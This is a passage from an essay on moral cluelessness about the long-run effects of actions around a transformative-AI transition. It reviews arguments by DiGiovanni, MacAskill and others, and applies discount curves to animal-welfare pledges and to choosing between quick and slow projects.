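*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) develops a substitute for expected value that accounts for outcomes we haven't imagined. The method evaluates a strategy under every plausible way of filling in the missing details. If one strategy is better than another under some of these and worse under others, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer it. DiGiovanni argues that this happens whenever people try to choose the strategy with the best consequences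 for everyone, everywhere and at all times.

Some critics expect the unknown considerations to cancel out. They argue that a person's estimate today should already be an average of the estimates they might have after learning more. If new discoveries are equally likely to raise it by 100 or lower it by 100, the possibility of making them is no reason to change it now. DiGiovanni replies that nothing justifies assuming the two are equally likely. People tend to notice hypotheses they find interesting, so the ones they know about are a biased sample, and the direction of the bias is unclear.

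This disagreement is about whether people whose evidence points in several directions should settle on a middling number or give no number at all. DiGiovanni reports an objection from Nate Soares, a researcher on AI alignment, that people have to choose something anyway. They do, but that doesn't give them a reason to choose one action over another. Lewis argues that people's judgements about which actions are better are at least slightly more reliable than chance, which would make *s* greater than one half. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has ever checked such judgements against the total consequences of an action, so their only support comes from much easier forecasts.

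If DiGiovanni's argument applied to too many decisions, that would be a reason to doubt it. Greaves points out that choosing a degree, having a child or going to war also involves conflicting considerations that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed, which she takes as a sign that the problem may be shallower than it seems. DiGiovanni replies that people can trust their judgement when they understand how a situation works and have often succeeded in similar ones. Both conditions hold for someone choosing a present for an old friend, but neither holds for someone trying to improve the next million years. This reply explains the extreme cases well but doesn't settle the many cases in between, such as a law on testing AI systems before release, which resembles earlier safety laws in some ways but has no precedent in others.

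### How the transition makes the sign harder to judge

Work that makes AI safer may also speed up its development. Suppose a new technique would lower the chance of AI takeover from 15 to 14 percent if nothing else changed. The technique also makes AI systems more reliable, so companies can sell them sooner and invest the profits in faster development. If the earlier transition leaves less time for other precautions and raises the risk by two percentage points, the chance of takeover ends up at 16 percent. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size depends on business decisions that the technique's inventors don't control.

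The funding of OpenAI shows that this is a practical problem. Thorstad notes that effective altruists put at least $30 million into the company, hoping to make the industry more careful about safety. Many longtermists now doubt that OpenAI has been a strong advocate for safety. If the money mainly helped the company build powerful systems sooner, its largest effect may have been the opposite of what the donors wanted.

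The sign of one project can also depend on the success of another. Suppose the future is worth *K* if AI obeys a government that answers to the public, −*K* if it obeys a tyrant, and zero if AI systems take control themselves. (The zero is only there to simplify the sums.) Let *g* be the chance that such a government is in charge, given that AI obeys anyone. A project that raises the chance of obedient AI by one percentage point is then worth

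0.01 × (2*g* − 1)*K*

The project is worth 0.002*K* if *g* is 0.6 and does equal harm if *g* is 0.4. A separate campaign against the concentration of power could therefore determine whether technical work on alignment is good or bad, and the engineers doing that work cannot tell which by studying their own project.

Several doubts of this kind add up quickly. Suppose an action looks good at first, and *n* further considerations each have an independent probability *r* of reversing the verdict. The action is still good if the number of reversals is even, and the formula for its expected value becomes

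(1 − 2*r*)^*n* × *K*

With a 20 percent chance of reversal each time, one consideration reduces the expected value to 0.6*K*, three reduce it to about 0.22*K*, and ten to less than 0.01*K*. This is the near-cancellation that Thorstad reaches by a different argument. But if the chance of reversal, *r*, could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a single consideration is enough to produce the range of −0.2*K* to 0.2*K*, and further calculation can't narrow that range.

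The transition is likely to bring many such considerations, since it may involve minds that people can copy, weapons nobody has invented yet and unprecedented political systems. Someone who wanted to protect workers in 1780 could at least observe them, but a campaigner today who wants to protect digital minds in 2100 does not know which of them will be conscious, what will please or hurt them, or whether legal rights would do more for them or for whoever could afford the most copies.

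### Forecasting years instead of millennia

A natural reply is that the transition makes prediction easier by bringing the important date closer. If lock-in happens in 2036 and fixes whatever is then in place, forecasters need to predict only whether a reform will last until 2036 and what will become fixed, not the reform's effects over the next thousand years. Ten years is well within the period for which forecasters have a track record, even if it is mixed.

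A sceptic can answer that calendar time is the wrong measure of a forecast's difficulty. If AI compresses a century of change into a decade, a ten-year forecast may be about as hard as a hundred-year forecast used to be. The AI researchers' forecast for a Millennium Prize problem was almost 30 years too late, even though they were predicting one measurable achievement in their own field. Predicting how a treaty will work during the transition involves many fields.

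The nearer date also doesn't make it easier to judge which outcome is better. Someone who correctly predicts which constitution AI will enforce must still judge whether it will be good to live under for a million years, including for kinds of minds that do not yet exist. Suppose a forecaster has a 70 percent chance of correctly predicting which of two arrangements an action will favour, and a 70 percent chance of correctly judging which is better. The forecaster picks the right action if both judgements are right or both are wrong, so the chance of doing so is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58 percent. Raising the accuracy of the prediction to 90 percent increases this to 66 percent, and even perfect prediction would increase it only to 70 percent.

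So the reply rebuts the claim that long-run influence requires forecasts over thousands of years. It replaces that impossible task with a difficult forecast and a difficult moral judgement. People may be better at some moral judgements than at others. For example, they can more easily be confident that a future full of torture would be bad than that one form of democracy would serve digital minds better than another.

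### Conditions that look good in many futures

Another approach is to look for conditions that would help however the transition goes, such as trust between governments, honest public debate or institutions that correct their mistakes. If promoting a condition raises expected value under every reasonable set of probabilities, we don't need precise probabilities to prefer it to doing nothing, even under the maximality rule.

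A condition can help in most futures and still have negative expected value, for example if it adds one unit of value in each of nine out of ten equally likely futures and destroys ten units in the tenth. Trust between governments could make a safety treaty possible, but it could also help a few rulers agree to divide the world and suppress everyone else. Good institutions could improve public decisions or make a country better at winning a dangerous race. DiGiovanni objects that calling a strategy "robust" doesn't justify it unless someone can explain why it should do well in futures nobody has considered.

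Almost no condition can be guaranteed to help in every imaginable future, so requiring that guarantee would rule out nearly everything. A more reasonable test is whether the ways a condition could do harm are as specific and likely as the ways it could help. Honest debate probably passes this test more easily than faster economic growth, because it makes people more likely to discover their mistakes, while growth makes them richer whether or not they are mistaken.

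Some AI alignment researchers would apply this idea to the transition itself. They expect that a small group may end up with the power to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. They propose that this group use its power to make the world safe and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral growth. They don't want the group to impose its own opinions, or those of its company, its country or even humanity today. If the Romans had been able to make their moral code permanent, slavery and gladiatorial games might have lasted forever, and people in the future may see some of our customs as we now see those.

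The value of waiting can be calculated. Suppose the world must choose between two arrangements, the right choice is worth *K*, the wrong one is worth −*K*, and people today can do no better than guess. Deciding now has an expected value of zero. If their successors would choose correctly 80 percent of the time, leaving the decision to them is worth 0.6*K*. But there may be a chance *c* that someone worse seizes control in the meantime and imposes the wrong arrangement. Waiting is then worth

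(1 − *c*) × 0.6*K* − *cK*

This is positive as long as *c* is below 37.5 percent. So keeping options open can be sensible even for someone who has no idea which arrangement is better, if they believe that later people will judge better and will probably get the chance to choose.

A sceptic will question both beliefs. The successors might be less wise, especially if competition has selected them for ruthlessness or a ruler has designed them to be loyal. A group powerful enough to keep everyone else's options open could also close them, a danger Hanson warned about with central powers that protect moral reflection. An open future also leaves room for terrible choices, so someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most might prefer a permanent ban on torture to a free debate that could end by allowing it.

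The proposal is also not neutral about values. Somebody has to decide which process counts as healthy, who takes part, and whether animals and digital minds have a say. These choices are narrower than a complete vision of the good life, and people with very different visions could agree on them. That makes the proposal one of the better answers to cluelessness, but it still relies on a judgement about which people and procedures will lead to good decisions.

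### Whether takeover is a special case

Many longtermists doubt that anyone can predictably improve the quality of the distant future but are confident that preventing an AI takeover is good. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay on path-dependence that these positions conflict. AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own after a takeover, so someone who calls that outcome bad for the long run is judging that one civilisation would be better than another, not just that a full universe would be better than an empty one.

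MacAskill sees no good reason to allow that judgement but forbid similar ones, such as whether the future would go better if the United States or China came to dominate the world this century. The argument also applies to human extinction, since other species or aliens would probably take our place. Someone who expects the replacements to be just as good on average should still want to prevent extinction, but should value doing so about 75 percent less than if extinction were certain to leave the universe empty.

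A consistent sceptic can accept the parallel and give up both judgements. They could still oppose a takeover because it might kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough for most people. But they could no longer say that AI safety work is a rare exception to our ignorance about the far future. Mogensen comes close to this position, expecting that impartial altruists who follow the maximality rule will not be obliged to favour such work, because there is so little evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims.

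Other sceptics may say that the two judgements differ in difficulty. Human societies share a biology and a long history, so they might resemble each other more than they resemble a civilisation built by AI with goals nobody chose. MacAskill replies that futures under human control probably vary enormously in value as well. Both can be right. Suppose someone thinks the probability that a human-led future would be better than an AI-led one is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the probability that an American-led future would be better than a Chinese-led one is between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected advantage of a human-led future over an AI-led one is then between 0.2*K* and 0.8*K*, and that of an American-led future over a Chinese-led one is between −0.2*K* and 0.4*K*. Both estimates require a judgement about the quality of distant futures, but only the first is positive across its whole range.

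MacAskill's argument therefore defeats the claim that such judgements are always hopeless, at least for anyone who maintains that takeover would be bad in the long run. It does not show that all such judgements are equally easy. It also concerns outcomes, while people can only choose projects, whose effects on those outcomes may be uncertain. Suppose a donor is 90 percent confident that a takeover would make the future worse, and thinks there is a 45 to 65 percent chance that a particular grant would make takeover less likely rather than more likely. The chance that the grant pushes the future in the right direction is then between 46 and 62 percent.

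## How the argument changes which projects look worthwhile

Charities have to choose projects before anyone knows how much influence the transition will erase or whether the remaining influence will do good. Farm animal advocates have applied the argument using numbers, because much of their work is winning promises that take effect years later. In a typical campaign, a food company pledges to buy only cage-free eggs by a set date. A pledge that campaigners won in Poland in 2018 might fall due in 2025 and help hens for decades after that. If the transition comes in the 2030s, much of the expected benefit would come after it.

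### Paying off in time, or having a reason to last

In July 2025, Vaintrob and West (2025) published *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* in response to a request from the charity Anima International for advice on how animal advocates should respond to transformative AI. They spent about three days on the work. Both mostly think about AI and know less about animal advocacy, and they ask readers to treat their conclusions as best guesses.

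On this argument, projects should be sorted by the period they are meant to affect. A project aimed at the fairly normal years before the transition should produce its benefits within those years. For a project aimed at the world afterwards, there should be a specific reason to expect that its effects will last and will be good in many different versions of that world. Without such a reason, its later effects should count as roughly zero. If McDonald's will honour a cage-free pledge for only ten years, advocates should count only the suffering the pledge prevents in those ten years.

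Vaintrob and West reject the argument that there could be so many farms after the transition that even a tiny chance of improving them is worth a great deal. They think an action's effects on such a strange world could just as easily be harmful. Their estimate of zero therefore depends on possible benefits and harms cancelling out, as well as on effects fading. Fading alone would not justify it, because in the three-stage model most of the expected influence still came after the transition when the pass-through fraction was only 1 percent. Anyone with good evidence that an effect would be beneficial if it lasted has to count it, even if it probably won't last.

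### The discount curve

The advice came with a revision of Šimčikas's estimate, in *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, of how many years of benefit a cage-free pledge brings. For each future year, the original method takes the share of a company's hens that would be cage-free with the pledge, subtracts the share that would be cage-free without any professional campaigning, and multiplies the difference by the chance that the pledge is still relevant. The yearly results add up to 26 years of impact.

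The share without a campaign rises over time, mainly because the European Union may ban cages anyway, perhaps with a deadline around 2055. This is complement persistence, and it would limit the pledge's effect even if AI never changed anything. The pledge could also become irrelevant if humanity dies out, society collapses, cultured meat takes over, or breeders produce hens that do not suffer. Šimčikas put the chance of one of these events at 1.5 percent a year until 2049 and 2.5 percent a year for the century after that. At those rates, a pledge has a 50 percent chance of still being relevant after 37 years.

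Vaintrob and West drew a steeper curve to allow for AI, which reduces the 37 years to nine. They call the curve oversimplified and do not strongly endorse it, but they feel fairly strongly that advocates should apply some discount for AI. Even a flat rate of 10 percent a year, which gives a half-life of 6.6 years, would do. Their crudest suggestion is to ignore anything that takes more than ten years to produce benefits.

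The steeper curve cuts the median from 37 years to nine, but it reduces a pledge's value by a smaller proportion. Suppose a pledge would make its full difference from 2025 until a European ban in 2055. At Šimčikas's rates, its expected benefit is about 24 years. At a constant rate of about 7.4 percent a year, which gives a median of nine years, the expected benefit is about 12 years, and at 10 percent it is about nine. At the 7.4 percent rate, the benefit falls by only half while the median falls by three-quarters, because the ban would have ended the pledge's effect in 2055 whatever happened with AI.

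Discounting lowers the estimated value of a project more when the project is slow to start. Many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, as Harris (2025) notes in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*. The Shrimp Welfare Project supplies farms with machines that stun shrimp before slaughter. In a comment on the review, Vasco Grilo estimated that a donation to the project starts helping shrimp after about 1.6 years and keeps helping them for ten. Counting only the first ten years after the donation would include 84 percent of that benefit, and counting only the first five would include 34 percent. With a five-year cutoff, a campaign that takes five years to make a difference would count for nothing.

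No data exist on how pledges fare during technological upheaval, so neither curve is based on any. Šimčikas relied partly on a Metaculus forecast that people will slaughter about as many chickens in 2052 as now, but only 12 percent as many in 2122. When a reader suggested raising the yearly rates to reflect short AI timelines, Šimčikas agreed that this would work and conceded that the original rates could have allowed more for human extinction.

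### Six futures for a cage-free pledge

Lewis Bollard, a grantmaker who specialises in farm animals, questioned the discount to zero in a comment on the review. He listed six situations that the McDonald's pledge might face in 2050:

1. No physical humans are left, perhaps because everyone has become a mind upload.
2. Humans remain, but they eat something quite different, such as cultivated meat (meat grown from cells).
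3. Society has changed radically, and people eat similar foods but no longer want McDonald's.
4. Society has changed radically, but McDonald's survives.
5. AGI turns out to matter about as much as the internet.
6. There is no AGI.

Bollard agreed that the pledge is irrelevant in the first three futures but did not find them obviously more likely than the other three. People may still want cheap, convenient food from a familiar brand, and McDonald's could dismiss all its staff and still have no reason to drop the pledge.

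West answered that advocates should not assume by default that a pledge will keep its value, even if McDonald's survives. Companies already use a 40 percent rise in egg prices as an excuse for abandoning pledges, and the upheaval of the global order would give them a stronger excuse. An economy that can run McDonald's without people would probably also have a more profitable method than caged hens. The pledge would then have no effect, and the new method might be even crueller. West accepted that advocates should not value pledges much less if AI's impact resembles the internet's. But a future without AGI isn't necessarily safe for pledges either, since a nuclear war could be the reason AGI was never built.

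Michael Dickens went further and thought AI would almost certainly either stall or radically change the world. Even the weakest form of AGI would supply huge numbers of world-class researchers, and Dickens could not imagine that mattering only as much as the internet. Dickens expected life a decade after transformative AI to be as unfamiliar to us as McDonald's would have been to a medieval person. Dickens gave the first future a 65 percent chance, including a 50 percent chance that everyone dies, the second and sixth 15 percent each, and the fifth practically no chance.

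The table compares what these views imply for 2050. It counts the pledge as relevant in all of the last three futures, which is a generous assumption.

| View | Chance that the pledge is still relevant in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Šimčikas's original curve | 69% |
| Bollard's six futures, if all are equally likely | 50% |
| Dickens's probabilities | 15–20% |
| A constant rate with a median of nine years | 15% |
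| A flat 10% a year | 7% |

Someone who shared Dickens's view of AI would choose a discount close to the one Vaintrob and West propose. That discount looks too steep to anyone who thinks radical change may come late. Freitas-Groff, whose study of referendums measured how long policies last, commented that the first three futures might also happen much later than many people expect. He put the chance that AGI's impact takes more than ten years, or is not that radical, at over 50 percent.

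The dispute is partly about whether people will still farm animals. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* (2026) estimates an 80 percent chance that transformative AI leads to workable cultivated meat and, if it does, a 40 percent chance that this meat makes up most production. Together these give a 32 percent chance that factory farms become obsolete. The essay's main reason for doubt is that the robots and biological knowledge that make cultivated meat cheap would also make animal meat cheap. If a year's supply of either cost about $10, a rich person would buy whichever they preferred, and most people now prefer meat from animals.

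That estimate assumes that humans as we know them continue to exist. Some people who work on AI safety replied that they do not expect this even if things go well. They picture a world run by digital minds, in which any remaining biological humans matter about as much as the Amish do today. A company that wanted to mine Venus, for example, would send robots, which don't eat meat. Much of the disagreement between animal advocates and AI researchers therefore comes from imagining different futures.

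In his own essay, *What could AI mean for animals?*, Bollard doubts both a utopia in which AI ends factory farming and a dystopia in which AI spreads it across the galaxy. Participants in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* in March 2026 were also divided on whether AGI that goes well for humans will go well for animals. One participant in the discussion thread, *AGI & Animals* (2026), saw a slight majority against the claim in the final vote, and a lot of uncertainty.

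The McDonald's pledge may not survive the transition even if factory farms do. It could also survive but make no difference, if people become so rich that they would pay for cage-free eggs anyway. Counting the pledge's benefits afterwards therefore requires some reason to think that the pledge itself will still change how hens live, as well as a good chance that factory farms will persist.

### Whether to make AI care about animals

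If pledges are unlikely to last, advocates might try to influence AI systems instead. They could persuade developers to write "sentient beings" rather than "humans" in the documents that guide a model's training. They could also create tests of how models treat animals, or write training text that encourages concern for animals. Vaintrob and West think this is probably good, but less clearly good than it seems, for three reasons.

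Changes to today's models may not carry over to the later models that matter. Traits can pass from one model to the next, and developers may keep copying the same guiding documents. But a company could adopt an entirely new training method, or drop a value that annoys customers, such as a concern for animals that makes a model refuse to explain how to cook veal. A law or a long-term commitment from a developer might last longer than a change to one model's instructions.

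The values of AI systems may also have little effect on how animals live. Making today's farmers more compassionate would change little, because farms that avoid cruelty usually cannot compete without outside support. AI systems that cared about animals might face similar pressure and lose out to those that didn't. Or humans might keep the important decisions for themselves.

The third doubt is that such values could backfire. If animal farming would otherwise have ended because it became unprofitable, an AI system with fixed beliefs about how to treat farmed animals might keep it going in some improved form. A commenter, Alistair Stewart, described a version in which an AI system aims to reduce the suffering of farmed animals and prevents the abolition of farming because it could not pursue that aim without farms.

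Dickens objected that an AI system capable of misunderstanding its values so badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway. But a value can also do harm when the system understands it perfectly. West's example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which gives every being a right against genetic changes that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. If AI enforced that right permanently, it might prevent anyone from breeding farm animals that feel less pain, even though the right sounds friendly to animals. The mistake would be in the rule, so better alignment would only make its enforcement more reliable.

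A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on this last doubt. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a change to today's models reaches the systems that matter, and a 30 percent chance that those systems' values then decide how animals live. If the change has a 60 percent chance of being good and is otherwise equally bad, its expected value is 0.2 × 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 1.2 percent of what is at stake. If the chance of being good is 90 percent, the expected value rises to 4.8 percent. If it is 45 percent, the expected value is negative, and making the change more likely to last would increase the expected harm. Advocates should therefore not aim for persistence alone.

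For this reason, Vaintrob and West prefer general values to specific rules about, say, hens. A general concern for sentient beings could still apply if farms disappeared and most remaining animals were wild, which they think likely. They expect some new technology to replace farm animals, as tractors replaced oxen, while people keep wild animals out of attachment to nature. However, general values leave more to the AI system's judgement, which an advocate has to trust. Harris warns of a more immediate risk: models that seem excessively pro-animal could provoke a public backlash or alienate the AI researchers whose help advocates need.

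Vaintrob and West are more hopeful about stopping bad rules from becoming permanent. The US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which can keep animal farming profitable when demand is low. If AI enforced a similar rule after the transition, farms could go on raising animals that nobody wanted to eat. A treaty that protected "historical practices" could have the same result. Preventing such a rule would have a lasting effect, and its value is easier to judge than that of most projects, since hardly anyone would gain from the farms. But Vaintrob and West found no concrete opportunities to do this, so they recommend research into them rather than large grants.

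### Comparing projects by when they pay off

The same reasoning applies to any cause. Suppose two projects start at the beginning of 2027 and cost the same. The quick one starts to help after two years and the slow one after fifteen. Each then helps for ten years, unless the transition comes first and ends the benefit. The quick project does 10 units of good a year, while the slow one does 30 because it aims for something more ambitious, such as changing a national law or building a new research field.

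A third option is flexible capacity, meaning savings, skilled staff and contacts that people can put to whatever use turns out best. In this example, the people who have it wait until 2030, find out when the transition will come, and then start whichever of the two projects does more good in the time left. The last option is work on the transition itself, such as research on preventing an AI takeover. The table shows how many units of good each project does before the transition.

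| Project | Transition in 2032 | Transition in 2040 | Transition in 2052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off after two years | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Pays off after fifteen years | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Flexible capacity, used from 2030 | 0, unless it goes to work on the transition | 80 | 210 |
| Work on the transition, ready after two years | Ready in time | Ready in time | Ready in time, but perhaps out of date |

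The slow project loses all its value in two of the three cases. Even a transition in 2040, which would leave time for the quick project to do all its good, would come two years before the slow project had helped anyone. There is also no particular reason to expect the slow project's effects to last beyond the transition, unlike the effects of work that changes how the transition goes. And once an organisation has spent ten years on the project, that work is hard to put to another use.

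But if the three dates are equally likely, the slow project averages 100 units, flexible capacity about 97 and the quick project about 77. The slow project's larger benefits make up for the risk. A project that loses the most from an early transition can therefore still be a good choice if it would achieve enough when the transition comes later.

How much better a slow project has to be depends on the yearly chance *d* that the transition arrives and ends its benefits. The two projects have the same pattern of benefits, 13 years apart. So the slow one's expected good, compared with the quick one's, shrinks by a factor of

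(1 − *d*)^13

At 1.5 percent a year, the slow project needs to do about 1.2 times as much good as the quick one to be worth choosing. At 7.4 percent, the constant rate that gives a nine-year median, it needs to do about 2.7 times as much, and at 10 percent about 3.9 times. A slow project that does three times as much good a year is therefore the better choice under the nine-year median but the worse one under the simpler 10 percent rule. Advocates who use these discounts should check whether a small change in the rate would change their ranking of projects.

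The forecasts of late 2026 disagree by much more than that. A slow project has a good chance of helping someone if the median dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey are right. But Lifland and colleagues forecast much earlier dates, and if they are right, a project that produces its first benefits in 2042 will help only if society takes a very long time to reorganise around AI.

### Holding resources for later

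Flexible capacity does well in the table because its holders learn the date of the transition two years before the earliest date it could happen. If they learned it only when the transition arrived, they would have done no good by then. Holding resources is therefore useful only to people who can recognise the right moment and act quickly. Harris suggests that charities build up financial reserves partly so that they can act at such moments without worrying about what their funders think.

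Some people would hold resources until after the transition. The commenter OscarD argued that animal advocates who expect transformative AI within about ten years should probably invest their money rather than give it now, because they will know much more once they see how things turn out. Investing also gives people who care about animals a larger share of future wealth, and perhaps of future influence. The plan fails if the transition leaves their money worthless or without influence, or if lock-in comes before they spend it.

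*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025) responds to the more general advice to wait, build resources and make new plans after the AI revolution. It argues that the transition may be slow and patchy, so some plans could keep working for years while others fail. It also points out that if AI makes the future too unpredictable for other projects, that unpredictability undermines a lot of work on AI too.

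### Work on the transition itself

Work on the transition has a deadline too. A fifteen-year programme to train AI safety researchers would not produce results before a transition in 2032, and neither would a fifteen-year programme to reform farming. If the transition comes in 2052, a safety technique developed in 2029 may not suit the AI systems in use by then. In that case, the work would have value only if later researchers built on it.

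AI can also make some projects more valuable. Making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons helps only a little if most would-be attackers don't know how to make the weapons. If AI supplied that knowledge, restricting the ingredients would matter much more. Similarly, banning a cruel farming technique is more valuable if AI is about to make the technique profitable. This is why *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* recommends judging projects one by one rather than dismissing whole causes.

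A critic commented that the essay answers the wrong argument, because AI work might deserve priority simply because so much is at stake, even if every other project kept its full value. The table above doesn't address this objection, since it covers only the value that projects lose because of the transition. A donor might accept that malaria nets will do as much good as ever and still think preventing an AI takeover is more important. But that donor needs evidence that a particular AI project will help. The case for nets barely depends on AI, because nets last about three years and most of their benefit will come before the transition unless it happens very soon.

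### What is lost if the transition comes late

Suppose a charity chooses the quick project because it expects the transition in 2032, and the transition comes in 2052. It has done 100 units of good instead of 300. If every charity made the same choice, the losses would be greater, because slow projects often support one another. By the 2040s there might be no new laws, and no researchers or experienced organisations to help get them passed.

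Focusing on immediate results would also leave the world in a worse condition when a late transition arrives. Harris considers this focus reasonable for people who doubt that they can predict or influence what follows AI, but is least optimistic about it. If advocates stop working to abolish factory farming, it is more likely to exist when the transition comes, and Harris thinks that matters far more in the long run than reducing suffering over the next few years. The slow project's 300 units don't include this effect, since they measure only the good the project does before the transition.

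The opposite mistake is to ignore the possibility of an early transition because slow projects are familiar. If a charity plans a fifteen-year campaign for a law and the transition arrives in year fourteen, the campaign will have helped nobody unless it changed people's minds. Some slow projects can reduce this risk by producing benefits along the way. A campaign for a national ban on cages could start with the companies most ready to change, so that some hens benefit within two years even if the ban never comes.

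Different people can also prepare for different transition dates. In a comment on the essay about factory farms, West wrote that someone could reasonably plan a career around the chance that AI will not be very transformative, or not soon. An experienced campaigner against factory farming may do more good by betting on a late transition than by starting again in AI policy, even if an early transition is somewhat more likely. That bet makes less sense for a new graduate without such experience, or for a movement in which nearly everyone is already betting on a late transition.
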